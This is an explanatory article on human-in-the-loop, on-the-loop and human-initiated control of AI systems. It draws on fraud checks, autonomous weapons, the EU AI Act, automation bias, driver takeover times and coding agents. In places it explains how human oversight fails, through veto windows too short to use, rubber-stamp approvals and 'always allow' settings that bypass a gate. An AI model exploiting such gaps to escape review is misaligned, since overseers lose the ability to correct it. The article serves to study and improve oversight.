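# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-initiated control of AI systems, and over-trust when time is short

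## What it means for a human to control an AI decision

Human control of AI decisions, a topic in engineering, law and military policy, concerns whether a person can stop a decision that a machine has prepared or already made, how long that takes, and how likely the person is to notice that the machine is wrong. The same AI system, such as a bank's fraud check, can run under very different kinds of control.

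Suppose a customer asks their bank to send £6,000 to an account they have never paid before. The bank's AI model compares the request with past payments and gives it a high fraud score. The decision chain is the series of steps from the customer's request to the bank either sending the money or not. The bank can place a person in this chain in several ways.

A bank might have its model send a payment to a queue, where an analyst reads the account history, perhaps phones the customer, and then blocks or releases the payment. The money doesn't move until the analyst acts.

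The model can instead block the payment at once and show the block on the analyst's screen. The analyst can lift the block, but it stays in place if the analyst is busy with another case.

The bank's fraud manager could instead switch the model on for the weekend and allow it to hold only transfers above £1,000 to new payees, for no longer than 24 hours each. The model then runs for two days without anybody looking at the payments it holds, and the manager reads the log on Monday.

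Now suppose the model is wrong, and the £6,000 is the deposit on a flat. With the queue, the bank refuses the payment only if the analyst makes the same mistake. This is human-in-the-loop control, in which nothing takes effect until a person contributes. With the automatic block, the mistake takes effect unless somebody notices and undoes it. This is human-on-the-loop control, in which the system acts by default and a person watching can stop or change what it does. Over the weekend nobody is watching, and only the 24-hour limit contains the damage. This is human-initiated control, in which a person decides whether and when to start the system and sets its limits, and the system then acts without further approval or dependable supervision.

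### Where the words came from

The loop in these phrases is a control loop, in which a device measures something, compares the measurement with a target, makes a correction and measures again, as a thermostat does. Military engineers in the 1950s built such loops to aim missiles, and some of the loops included a person. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old technical documents by hand and found the exact phrase "human in the loop" first in a US Naval Research Laboratory report of 1958, though they suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. Birmingham and Taylor, in a widely cited 1954 paper, wanted the operator's task to be mathematically as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than an amplifier's, and preferred a mechanical part wherever one would do, so the person was not there to exercise judgement. By 1963 "man out of the loop" was a catchphrase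 in the Apollo programme. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 2000 paper on touch-feedback devices, where it had nothing to do with supervision.

The idea of a person who supervises a machine instead of steering it owes much to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms for underwater work. Under supervisory control, an operator gives instructions to a device with its own computer, lets it act alone for short periods under restricted conditions, monitors it, and steps in when necessary. For example, the operator of a system then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could store a routine for unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, run it with a button, and take over by pulling the control stick or pressing "stop". Sheridan and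 Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of automation, which became so influential that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people took it.

The public meaning of these terms comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by what they can do without a person. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. A US Defense Department directive from the same year uses different terms. It calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Two people who agree on what a weapon does can therefore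 disagree about whether it is autonomous.

In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission adopted an expert group's list of ways to oversee an AI system: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. "In command" means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. This overlaps with human-initiated control but is much broader. The group's definition of "in the loop" also differs from the military one, since it requires only that a person be able to intervene in every decision cycle. A fraud model that blocks payments by itself would meet this definition if an analyst could lift any block, but by Human Rights Watch's wording that analyst is on the loop.

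The EU's AI Act, the binding law that followed in 2024, does not use the loop terms in its article on human oversight. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor them in use, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar means. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation moved the deadline for the act's main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 but left the oversight duty unchanged.

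Makers of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as changing and running code, are the newest users of these terms. They have the same choices as earlier users. An agent may wait for a developer's approval before every command, run while the developer watches, or work within a set of permissions until the task is finished.

These terms have become ambiguous over their history. Anderson and Fort list ten meanings of "human in the loop" alone. In one, used in machine learning since the early 1990s, the human is a person who helps to train an algorithm. A supplier who advertises a human in the loop may therefore mean only that people helped to train the model. Anderson and Fort would replace the terms with a new scale of human participation. That is probably more than someone judging a single system needs; one fixed meaning per term is enough. Their stronger objection is that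 the vocabulary has, from the beginning, treated the person both as a component of the machine and as its overseer. For example, an analyst who clicks through several hundred approvals in a shift is working as a component, despite being called an overseer.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Each of these arrangements works only as well as the reviewer, meaning the person who approves, watches or can stop the system's decisions. Much depends on how that person treats the system's output. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An analyst trusts a fraud model by thinking it is nearly always right, and relies on it by releasing a payment because the model gave it a low score.

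People usually rely on a system they trust, but not always. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated aid and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they doubt, as when an overloaded analyst accepts doubtful-looking scores because there is no time to do anything else. For Lee and See, trust is an attitude produced by beliefs about the system. That attitude produces an intention, which leads to an act if circumstances allow. In practice, the belief is the most useful part to identify, because it can be compared with the system's record.

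Over-trust is believing a system to be more reliable than it is in the case at hand. An analyst who has watched the fraud model catch stolen cards for a year over-trusts it if they assume it is equally good at spotting customers whom a swindler has talked into paying. The analyst may still be right about the model's average performance. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes one function or mode of a system from another.

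Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, as when the analyst releases a fraudulent payment because its score was low. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output, as when the analyst lifts a correct block because the last few blocks were false alarms. Lee and See, who use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse", give examples of both from outside banking. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

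Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, an analyst who used to read the account history before each decision now reads only the score. This bias produces two kinds of error, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates with examples from aviation. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot flying on autopilot fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter reading clearly differed from the flight plan.

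The engine example comes from a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. They staged an engine fire and had the automated checklist name the wrong engine. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the engine that was not on fire, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error, so the automated advice accounts for the 50-point difference between the groups, not the whole 75%.

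Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. One explanation is that people save effort by using the machine's cue as a shortcut and stop looking for themselves. The other is that they over-trust the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and her co-workers found a link between commission errors and the belief that computers decide better than people, but judged it relatively weak. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the reviewer never consults readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the reviewer sees contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. If they are right, over-reliance does not always indicate over-trust, because a reviewer may approve a wrong output out of haste or fatigue without overestimating the system. The remedies would also differ. Showing an analyst the account history may help if the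 analyst never opened it, but will help much less if the analyst has read it and still defers to the score.

### Grave errors and short deadlines

People most want human control over decisions where a machine's mistake could kill someone, but many of those decisions leave almost no time to check the machine. The US military's C-RAM is a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to an Army publication quoted by Human Rights Watch, a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. The military analyst Peter Singer says the same operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, and adds that few are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to a rocket, and its operator must decide almost instantly whether to fire. Because a person gives the command, the system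 is formally in-the-loop, but it is hard to see what the operator could check in that time. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is too limited to be effective.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches the type of human control to the pace of the work. Human approval suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits cases in which a human decision may come too late, and letting the system run alone may suit those in which regular communication with an operator is impossible. This is sensible engineering, but it means that a person can be left out of even a grave decision because there is too little time. Moving from approval to supervision may not help much, because a supervisor still has to notice an error and stop it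 before it does harm. Someone who is too slow to approve decisions may also be too slow to do this.

Short deadlines also shift the blame for errors. During the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts used an AI system called Lavender to produce lists of potential targets. According to accounts cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, the analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues classify the resulting errors as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, insofar as the analysts had no time to verify anything. This puts the responsibility on whoever set the pace. *Article 14* is open to a similar complaint. It requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't give reviewers more time to check each case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus on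 providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Some grave decisions can be made slowly, so the law can demand more human oversight of them. For remote biometric identification, *Article 14* forbids any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although member states may waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In some fast decisions, the system performs better than the person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, but only after the point when a human pilot would have pulled up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. More than three decades of research went into it, which fits the European Commission's 2019 principle that, other things being equal, a system needs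 more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over it.

A designer or auditor therefore has six questions to answer in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, if blocks do their harm before an analyst can read them, there is no need to measure how carefully the analyst reviews them.

1. Which arrangement is it in practice, whatever the label says?
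2. Does the reviewer have time to notice a problem and act on it before the outcome is fixed?
3. Can the reviewer properly examine as many decisions as the system sends?
4. How good is the review, counting both the wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through and the right ones that the reviewer rejects?
5. Which arrangement fits the stakes and the evidence of the system's reliability?
6. Does that arrangement work in use, when somebody tests it?

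## How to tell which kind of human control a system has

You can tell which kind of control a person has over a decision by what happens if they do nothing. Suppose a bank's fraud analyst goes home ill at noon. If the payments that the model has flagged wait for a decision, the analyst was in the loop. If the model keeps blocking payments, the analyst was on the loop, but only while they were there to lift a wrong block.

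In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) put the same test in terms of cause and effect. They call a person in the loop a gate, because no decision can take effect without that person's contribution, and a person on the loop a switch, because that person can redirect a process that would otherwise run without them.

Baum and Laux propose their own usage of the terms and chose not to survey the many competing definitions. Their proposal is practical because an auditor can check it by leaving the approval screen unattended during a trial and seeing whether decisions still take effect.

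Records of approvals and corrections may not show whether a person was in the loop or on it. A supervisor who ticked "agreed" beside a thousand decisions was in the loop only if those decisions would have waited for the tick. A log of 200 corrected decisions looks the same under either arrangement, because a person on the loop who steps in becomes necessary for that particular result. The auditor has to find out what happened to the decisions that nobody touched.

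The test identifies a person's position, not how well they do the job. Someone who must approve every decision is in the loop even if they click "approve" without thinking. Baum and Laux don't call that person an overseer, a term they reserve for someone who is prepared and well placed to monitor the system and step in, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many people read as requiring someone in the loop. A perfunctory click might satisfy that reading. The AI Act requires effective oversight, so Baum and Laux conclude that an attentive person on the loop may protect people better than an inattentive person in it.

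The test also doesn't show who is running the work. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in several systems described as human-in-the-loop, the person is in control and the AI only supports them. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion and a clerk who approves a model's output all day both count as gates, though their jobs have little in common.

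### Correcting a decision during, after or before it

Baum and Laux distinguish three times when a person outside the process can correct it. Synchronous correction happens while the system works, as when an analyst watching the screen lifts a mistaken block. Asynchronous correction comes afterwards, as when the fraud manager reads the log on Monday, sees that the model held a dozen house deposits, and changes the model's threshold. That helps next weekend's customers but not the dozen buyers. Anticipatory correction comes beforehand, when the manager sets the weekend's limits.

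Only synchronous correction can change the decision at hand. Correction is synchronous if the person can act before the output takes effect, even if the review is slow. Baum and Laux therefore classify a system that releases its decisions only after a periodic batch review as synchronous with a delay. That example fits badly with their own definition. The reviewer is in the loop if the batch cannot go out until somebody has reviewed it, and on the loop if it goes out at a set time whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

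Setting limits beforehand takes a different kind of judgement, because the manager has to think about every payment the model might hold over the weekend without seeing any of them. Baum and Laux expect this to still work for AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow. They add that the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They treat a setting that nobody can revisit during the system's life as part of the design, not as human involvement.

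Baum and Laux place all three timings under "on the loop". The label is clearer for someone judging a system if it covers only synchronous correction, because a manager who reads the log on Monday cannot stop Saturday's mistakes.

### What human-initiated control means

In human-initiated control, as in the bank's weekend run, a person decides to start the system and sets limits on where it may act, for how long, on what or whom, and how much. Even if the system has a supervisor, nobody is sure to notice an error and stop it in time. For example, if a drone's operator can recall it by radio but the enemy usually jams the radio, the launch is the last decision anyone can rely on.

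Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a missile that fits this definition closely. It is meant for air combat where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with an image-recognition program and steers into it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. The launch is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the missile can't fly without it, but it is a gate for the mission as a whole. The missile later selects a particular aircraft with no person involved.

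The arrangement is common but has no agreed name. "Human-initiated control" is much less settled than the two loop terms, and Baum and Laux do not use it. Their closest term is "anticipatory correction", which also covers limits on a system that runs all the time without anyone deciding to start it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, discuss a Dutch or "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack.

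The phrase "human-initiated" also has unrelated uses. In automated driving, it can describe a driver who takes back the wheel without a prompt from the car. This is nearly the opposite case, because the person is ending the system's run. For a digital assistant, it can mean that only the user starts an exchange, though the user may then approve or reject everything the assistant proposes.

Two other terms overlap with human-initiated control. "Human-in-command", a broad term from the European Commission's 2019 list, can include close supervision. The consultancy ML6 gives the example of a surgical robot that works within a surgeon's settings while the surgeon can halt it at any moment. That surgeon is on the loop, because the robot continues if the surgeon does nothing. "Human-out-of-the-loop" means only that no person takes part once the system is running. ML6's example is an underwater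 vehicle that cannot rely on contact with an operator. The vehicle is under human-initiated control if somebody chose its mission, area and return date. A vehicle that switches itself on and roams without limits is also out of the loop, but nobody controls it.

### Where the three arrangements sit on older scales

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the ten-level scale of automation in a 2000 paper and applied it separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A fraud model might do all of the gathering and analysis while a person chooses the action.

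At level 5 of their ten-level scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this step differs in kind from the others, because the system no longer waits for approval and the person can only stop it. They fault the scale for treating the step as just another increase in machine authority. They are right, at least for anyone trying to tell which kind of control a system has. A bank that moves its fraud model from level 4 to level 5 still needs its analyst for every decision. If the bank then moves to level 6, the analyst could be absent for a day without anyone noticing, because the model acts when nobody vetoes.

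Above level 6, the levels differ mostly in what people learn after the computer acts. The computer informs the person (level 7), informs the person only on request (level 8) or only when its own program calls for it (level 9), or ignores people altogether (level 10). A person who hears of an action at level 7 may still be on the loop if there is time to reverse it. The scale doesn't account for limits that a person sets beforehand, so a missile confined to one stretch of sea for ten minutes and a missile with no limits could both be at level 10.

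The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew up a shorter scale for weapons, which Amoroso and Tamburrini use in slightly modified form:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a supervisor keeps the power to abort.
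5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission.

At levels 1 to 3, the system can act only if the person allows it. At level 4, it can act without permission, but the person can stop it. Level 5 matches human-initiated control, provided the mission goals set real limits.

Even specialists place the same weapon on different levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini list Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, under level 4, with Phalanx, a gun that protects ships. Human Rights Watch described an Iron Dome operator who has to decide whether to fire, which would be level 3. The two accounts differ on whether the interceptor launches when the operator does nothing, which an observer could establish.

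A person's control at level 5 depends on how far the limits settle the outcome in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that when a force attacks objects whose existence and position it already knows, people have in effect chosen the targets during planning, but they would still require approval before the attack. They find the Dutch approach far too permissive for targets that turn up during the mission, especially near civilians, and consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control. Horowitz thinks that a commander who authorises such a mission has exercised judgement and remains accountable for it. The two sides disagree about whether a decision made before launch is enough, even though they could agree on what happens afterwards.

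### Why the US directive does not require a human in the loop

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. As in the 2012 version, this category includes supervised weapons, now called "operator-supervised", whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

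The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", operator-supervised ones to "on the loop", and autonomous ones to "out of the loop". This is roughly right, but the directive also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the targets they selected. The operator of such a missile is in the loop when choosing the target but has no part in what happens after launch.

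The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not mention a human in the loop, although many officials and commentators believe it requires one. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says the omission was deliberate and gives two reasons for it. Loop language suggests that a person continuously watches each weapon, which is untrue even of many conventional weapons already in service. It also confuses the operational level, where a person always authorises the mission and answers for it, with the tactical level, where there may be nobody who approves each shot.

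Horowitz's main example is Phalanx. An operator normally controls the gun directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person could track. Horowitz says the human judgement lies in the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to switch modes. If a person had to be in the loop for every shot, the ship couldn't use this mode when it needed it. The argument is strong for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, but weaker for the autonomous tank he also discusses, because a tank could meet a great variety of targets and circumstances. He expects the tank to need much more oversight. He also wants the US military to field more autonomous weapons, and considers the supposed requirement an obstacle.

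The directive does set limits close to those that define human-initiated control. A weapon must complete its engagements within the timeframe and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval if they fire only at objects, not people. The United States does use the loop phrase for nuclear weapons, promising in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

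These definitions may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so anyone relying on its wording should check for a later version.

A weapon's design can also fit one category while its use fits another. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. If crews work that way, they are in the loop, but a change in procedure could put them on the loop without any change to the drone.

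The table shows the nearest equivalents.

| Source | In the loop | On the loop | Human-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and Laux | Gate | Switch, with synchronous correction | Anticipatory correction comes closest |
| Ten-level scale of 2000 | Levels 2 to 5 | Level 6, and level 7 if there is time to reverse the action | No level of its own |
| Sharkey's scale, as modified by Amoroso and Tamburrini | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5, if the goals set real limits |
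| U.S. Department of Defense | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Other autonomous weapons |

### Four hard cases

Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes itself around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking is over before anyone could correct it, so the driver is not on the loop in any useful sense. If the driver can adjust how readily the brakes engage, Baum and Laux count that as anticipatory correction. It becomes human-initiated control if the driver also decides whether to switch the function on. If the manufacturer has fixed both the sensitivity and whether the function is on, the driver has no control over the braking.

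**A veto window of a few seconds.** A bank screen might show a payment, two buttons marked "release" and "refuse", and a ten-second countdown. The analyst is in the loop if the payment is held when the countdown ends, and on the loop if it goes out. If the window is too short for anyone to use, as the half-second veto on the C-RAM gun may be, the person is not even on the loop, because Baum and Laux's definition requires that some intervention by the person could change the outcome. Control then lies with whoever switched the gun on and set its limits. Whether a particular window is long enough can be determined by comparing it with the time a person needs.

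Suppose a lender's clerk is in the loop because they must sign every loan refusal, but in practice they sign whenever an outside agency's credit score is low. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a similar situation in the SCHUFA case, in which a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe the applicant no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced.

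The ruling does not change the clerk's causal position, and Baum and Laux say that their analysis does not settle what the law counts as a decision. The court looked at an earlier point in the chain, between the applicant's data and the score, where no person contributes anything.

For clerks of this kind, it also helps to ask, as Baum and Laux do, whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who sees a risk score for a defendant can still reason from the case file, using the score as one more piece of information. A surgeon using an augmented-reality display that marks types of tissue in the field of view could not form the same judgement without it. Both are in the loop. Long use can move a person from the judge's position towards the surgeon's. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually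 been shaped by the warning system's predictions. The clinician can still override an alert, but is a weak independent check because the judgement behind the override comes partly from the system.

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent edit files in one folder freely but makes it ask before deleting anything or installing software. The developer is in the loop for deletions and installations. They are on the loop for edits while they watch them appear and can undo them. When the developer goes to lunch, edits come under human-initiated control, although no setting has changed.

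Approvals in such a tool can also cover less, or more, than they seem to. If the developer clicks "always allow" for a command, every later use of it runs without further approval, so a gate has become a limit. If the developer approves a command that runs the project's tests, the tests may execute code that the agent has just written and nobody has read. The kind of control also depends on how the tool decides which commands need approval. If the developer wrote the list, a person set the limits, but if a model judges the risk of each command, nobody approves its judgement that a command is safe, and the developer sees only the commands it flags as risky.

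### Where the decision begins and ends

The car and the coding agent each combine all three arrangements, so one label for the whole product is nearly useless. ML6 makes the same point about development teams, whose first instinct is to pick one mode for an entire system. An auditor needs a label for each kind of decision, and so must say where each decision starts and stops. Baum and Laux accept that their categories depend on where those boundaries are set. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a guide to military AI, avoids some of the difficulty by calling a system human-in-the-loop only if it requires human input at every stage, but few systems outside the military would meet that standard.

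A sensible way to begin is to take the effect that matters to the people concerned and work backwards to the last person who could have changed it. For the bank's customer, that effect might be losing the flat. This could happen even if the bank refuses nothing, because the £6,000 stays in the queue while the analyst is away, and a seller who expected the deposit on Friday may not wait until Monday. The analyst is therefore in the loop for refusals but only on the loop for delays, since a delay happens by default and ends only when somebody acts.

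The starting point can be just as hard to determine. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. Under the definitions in the Pentagon's directive, this appears to be a semi-autonomous attack, because a person selected a specific group of targets. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm now searches the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander selected them 20 minutes ago or the drones are selecting them now. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a specific group and a model of tank does not, but the directive doesn't specify how long a formation remains the same one after it breaks up.

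## How to work out whether a person has time to intervene

A person watching a system can stop a mistake only if the whole intervention fits into the time before the mistake does harm. The check is an inequality:

*time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond*

If an analyst needs two seconds to notice a payment on the screen and 20 seconds to read the account history, a ten-second veto window is too short, however careful they are.

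The time budget is the period between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment a person can still change the outcome. It equals the time until harm minus the system's response time, and the four human steps have to fit within it. Driving researchers usually use the term for the whole period until the car reaches the obstacle, so their figures include the time the car needs to brake.

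A person's time to intervene starts when a sign of trouble reaches them, which may be long after the trouble began. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. The time available also depends on which sign the person is waiting for. In the real-vehicle tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping systems and issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left the lane. A driver who was watching the lane markings had more time than one who waited for the request.

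### What lengthens each step

Most of the measurements come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, in which people had to take back control from an automated car. Takeover time runs from the request or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering, so it covers the four human steps together.

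**Noticing** takes longer when the alert is easy to miss. Drivers who got only a visual alert took about 1.4 seconds longer than drivers who got a sound or a vibration, though only a few studies made the comparison.

**Understanding** takes longer when there is more to take in. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an experiment in which young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. People also need longer if they have lost situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them.

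**Deciding** takes longer when there are more options. In laboratory tasks, each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds a roughly constant amount to the response time (Hick's law). The evidence from driving is mixed. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times were 14.2% longer for each additional lane, perhaps because each lane gives the driver another option. Zhang and colleagues found shorter times in scenarios that required a choice between braking and steering, but those scenarios also tended to be more urgent.

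**Acting** takes longer when the reviewer's hands are busy, because they have to put something down first. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. In an office, the equivalent delay might be finding the right screen or reaching a manager who can authorise a block.

The time needed also includes **the system's response** after the person acts, which is easy to forget. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied recordings of takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when its driving assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the car came nearer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before, as measured by the gap divided by the closing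 speed. When drivers braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, even though many had started to brake or steer before it.

The steps a person takes in responding overlap. For example, a driver may grab the wheel before understanding why. Adding up pessimistic estimates for each step would overstate the total time, so it is better, where possible, to measure the whole interval from the sign of a problem to the person's response.

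### A car with four seconds to spare

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stationary obstacle becomes visible 120 metres ahead. The car will reach it in 120 ÷ 30 = 4 seconds.

The time the car needs to stop reduces the time the driver has to intervene. If the car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 900 ÷ 18 = 50 metres. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 70 metres, which the car covers in 2.3 seconds. This time budget is a little over half of the original four seconds.

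Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions. A driver who took that long would hit the obstacle at about 52 km/h. In the most urgent conditions, the average was 2.25 seconds, and a driver who took that long would stop 2.5 metres short of the obstacle. A designer who looked only at the average for urgent conditions might conclude that drivers have enough time to intervene.

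A large share of drivers can run out of time even when the average driver would not. Takeover times are skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. In the high-urgency experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation among drivers ranged from 0.80 to 1.44 seconds. If takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, and followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed times, about 38% of drivers would miss the 2.3-second limit and hit the obstacle. One in 20 would need more than 4.1 seconds and would reach the obstacle before braking at all.

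The meta-analysis reports an average of 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures how much the averages varied between experimental conditions, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so it can't be used to estimate how many individual drivers will be late. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread among drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest even more. They warn that collision risk depends on these outliers and that their averages can't establish a safe time budget.

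Experiments may also make drivers look faster than they are. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly. The averages also left out drivers who never responded. But nobody in a simulator is in danger, which may make people slower. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

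Takeover times measured in relaxed conditions don't show how long people need in an emergency, because people with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers with no emergency and found that drivers with a second task were slower and varied more. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which also reports the researchers' advice to design for the range and not only the average. That is good advice, but a designer should use the slow end of a distribution measured at the urgency the reviewer will face.

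A person may respond in time but still respond badly. The 51-study review linked shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, describe a road-object recognition task in which people working alone had an error probability of 0.20 with a five-second limit and 0.15 with six or eight seconds.

### Why people who only watch respond late

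The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who only monitor a system tend to respond late when it fails, and with a poor understanding of what is happening. The name can mislead, because a person who has lost track of the situation may still formally be on the loop, with a working stop button.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises research on this problem going back to 1995. Operators who monitor an automated system take in information more passively, detect failures later and need time to work out what state the system is in before they can intervene. More automation improves routine performance and often lowers the workload, but it makes recovery worse when the automation fails. Monitoring lengthens the noticing and understanding steps in the inequality, so a takeover test on a freshly briefed volunteer will underestimate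 how long someone needs after watching a reliable system for three hours.

The problem now affects software development. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes developers who have become so distant from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that the developers it studied rarely monitored their agents in real time. They mostly gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the finished work. Reviewing afterwards can be reasonable for an edit that stays in a draft, since the time budget lasts until somebody releases the code. It doesn't help if the agent deletes live data, because the harm is complete before the review begins.

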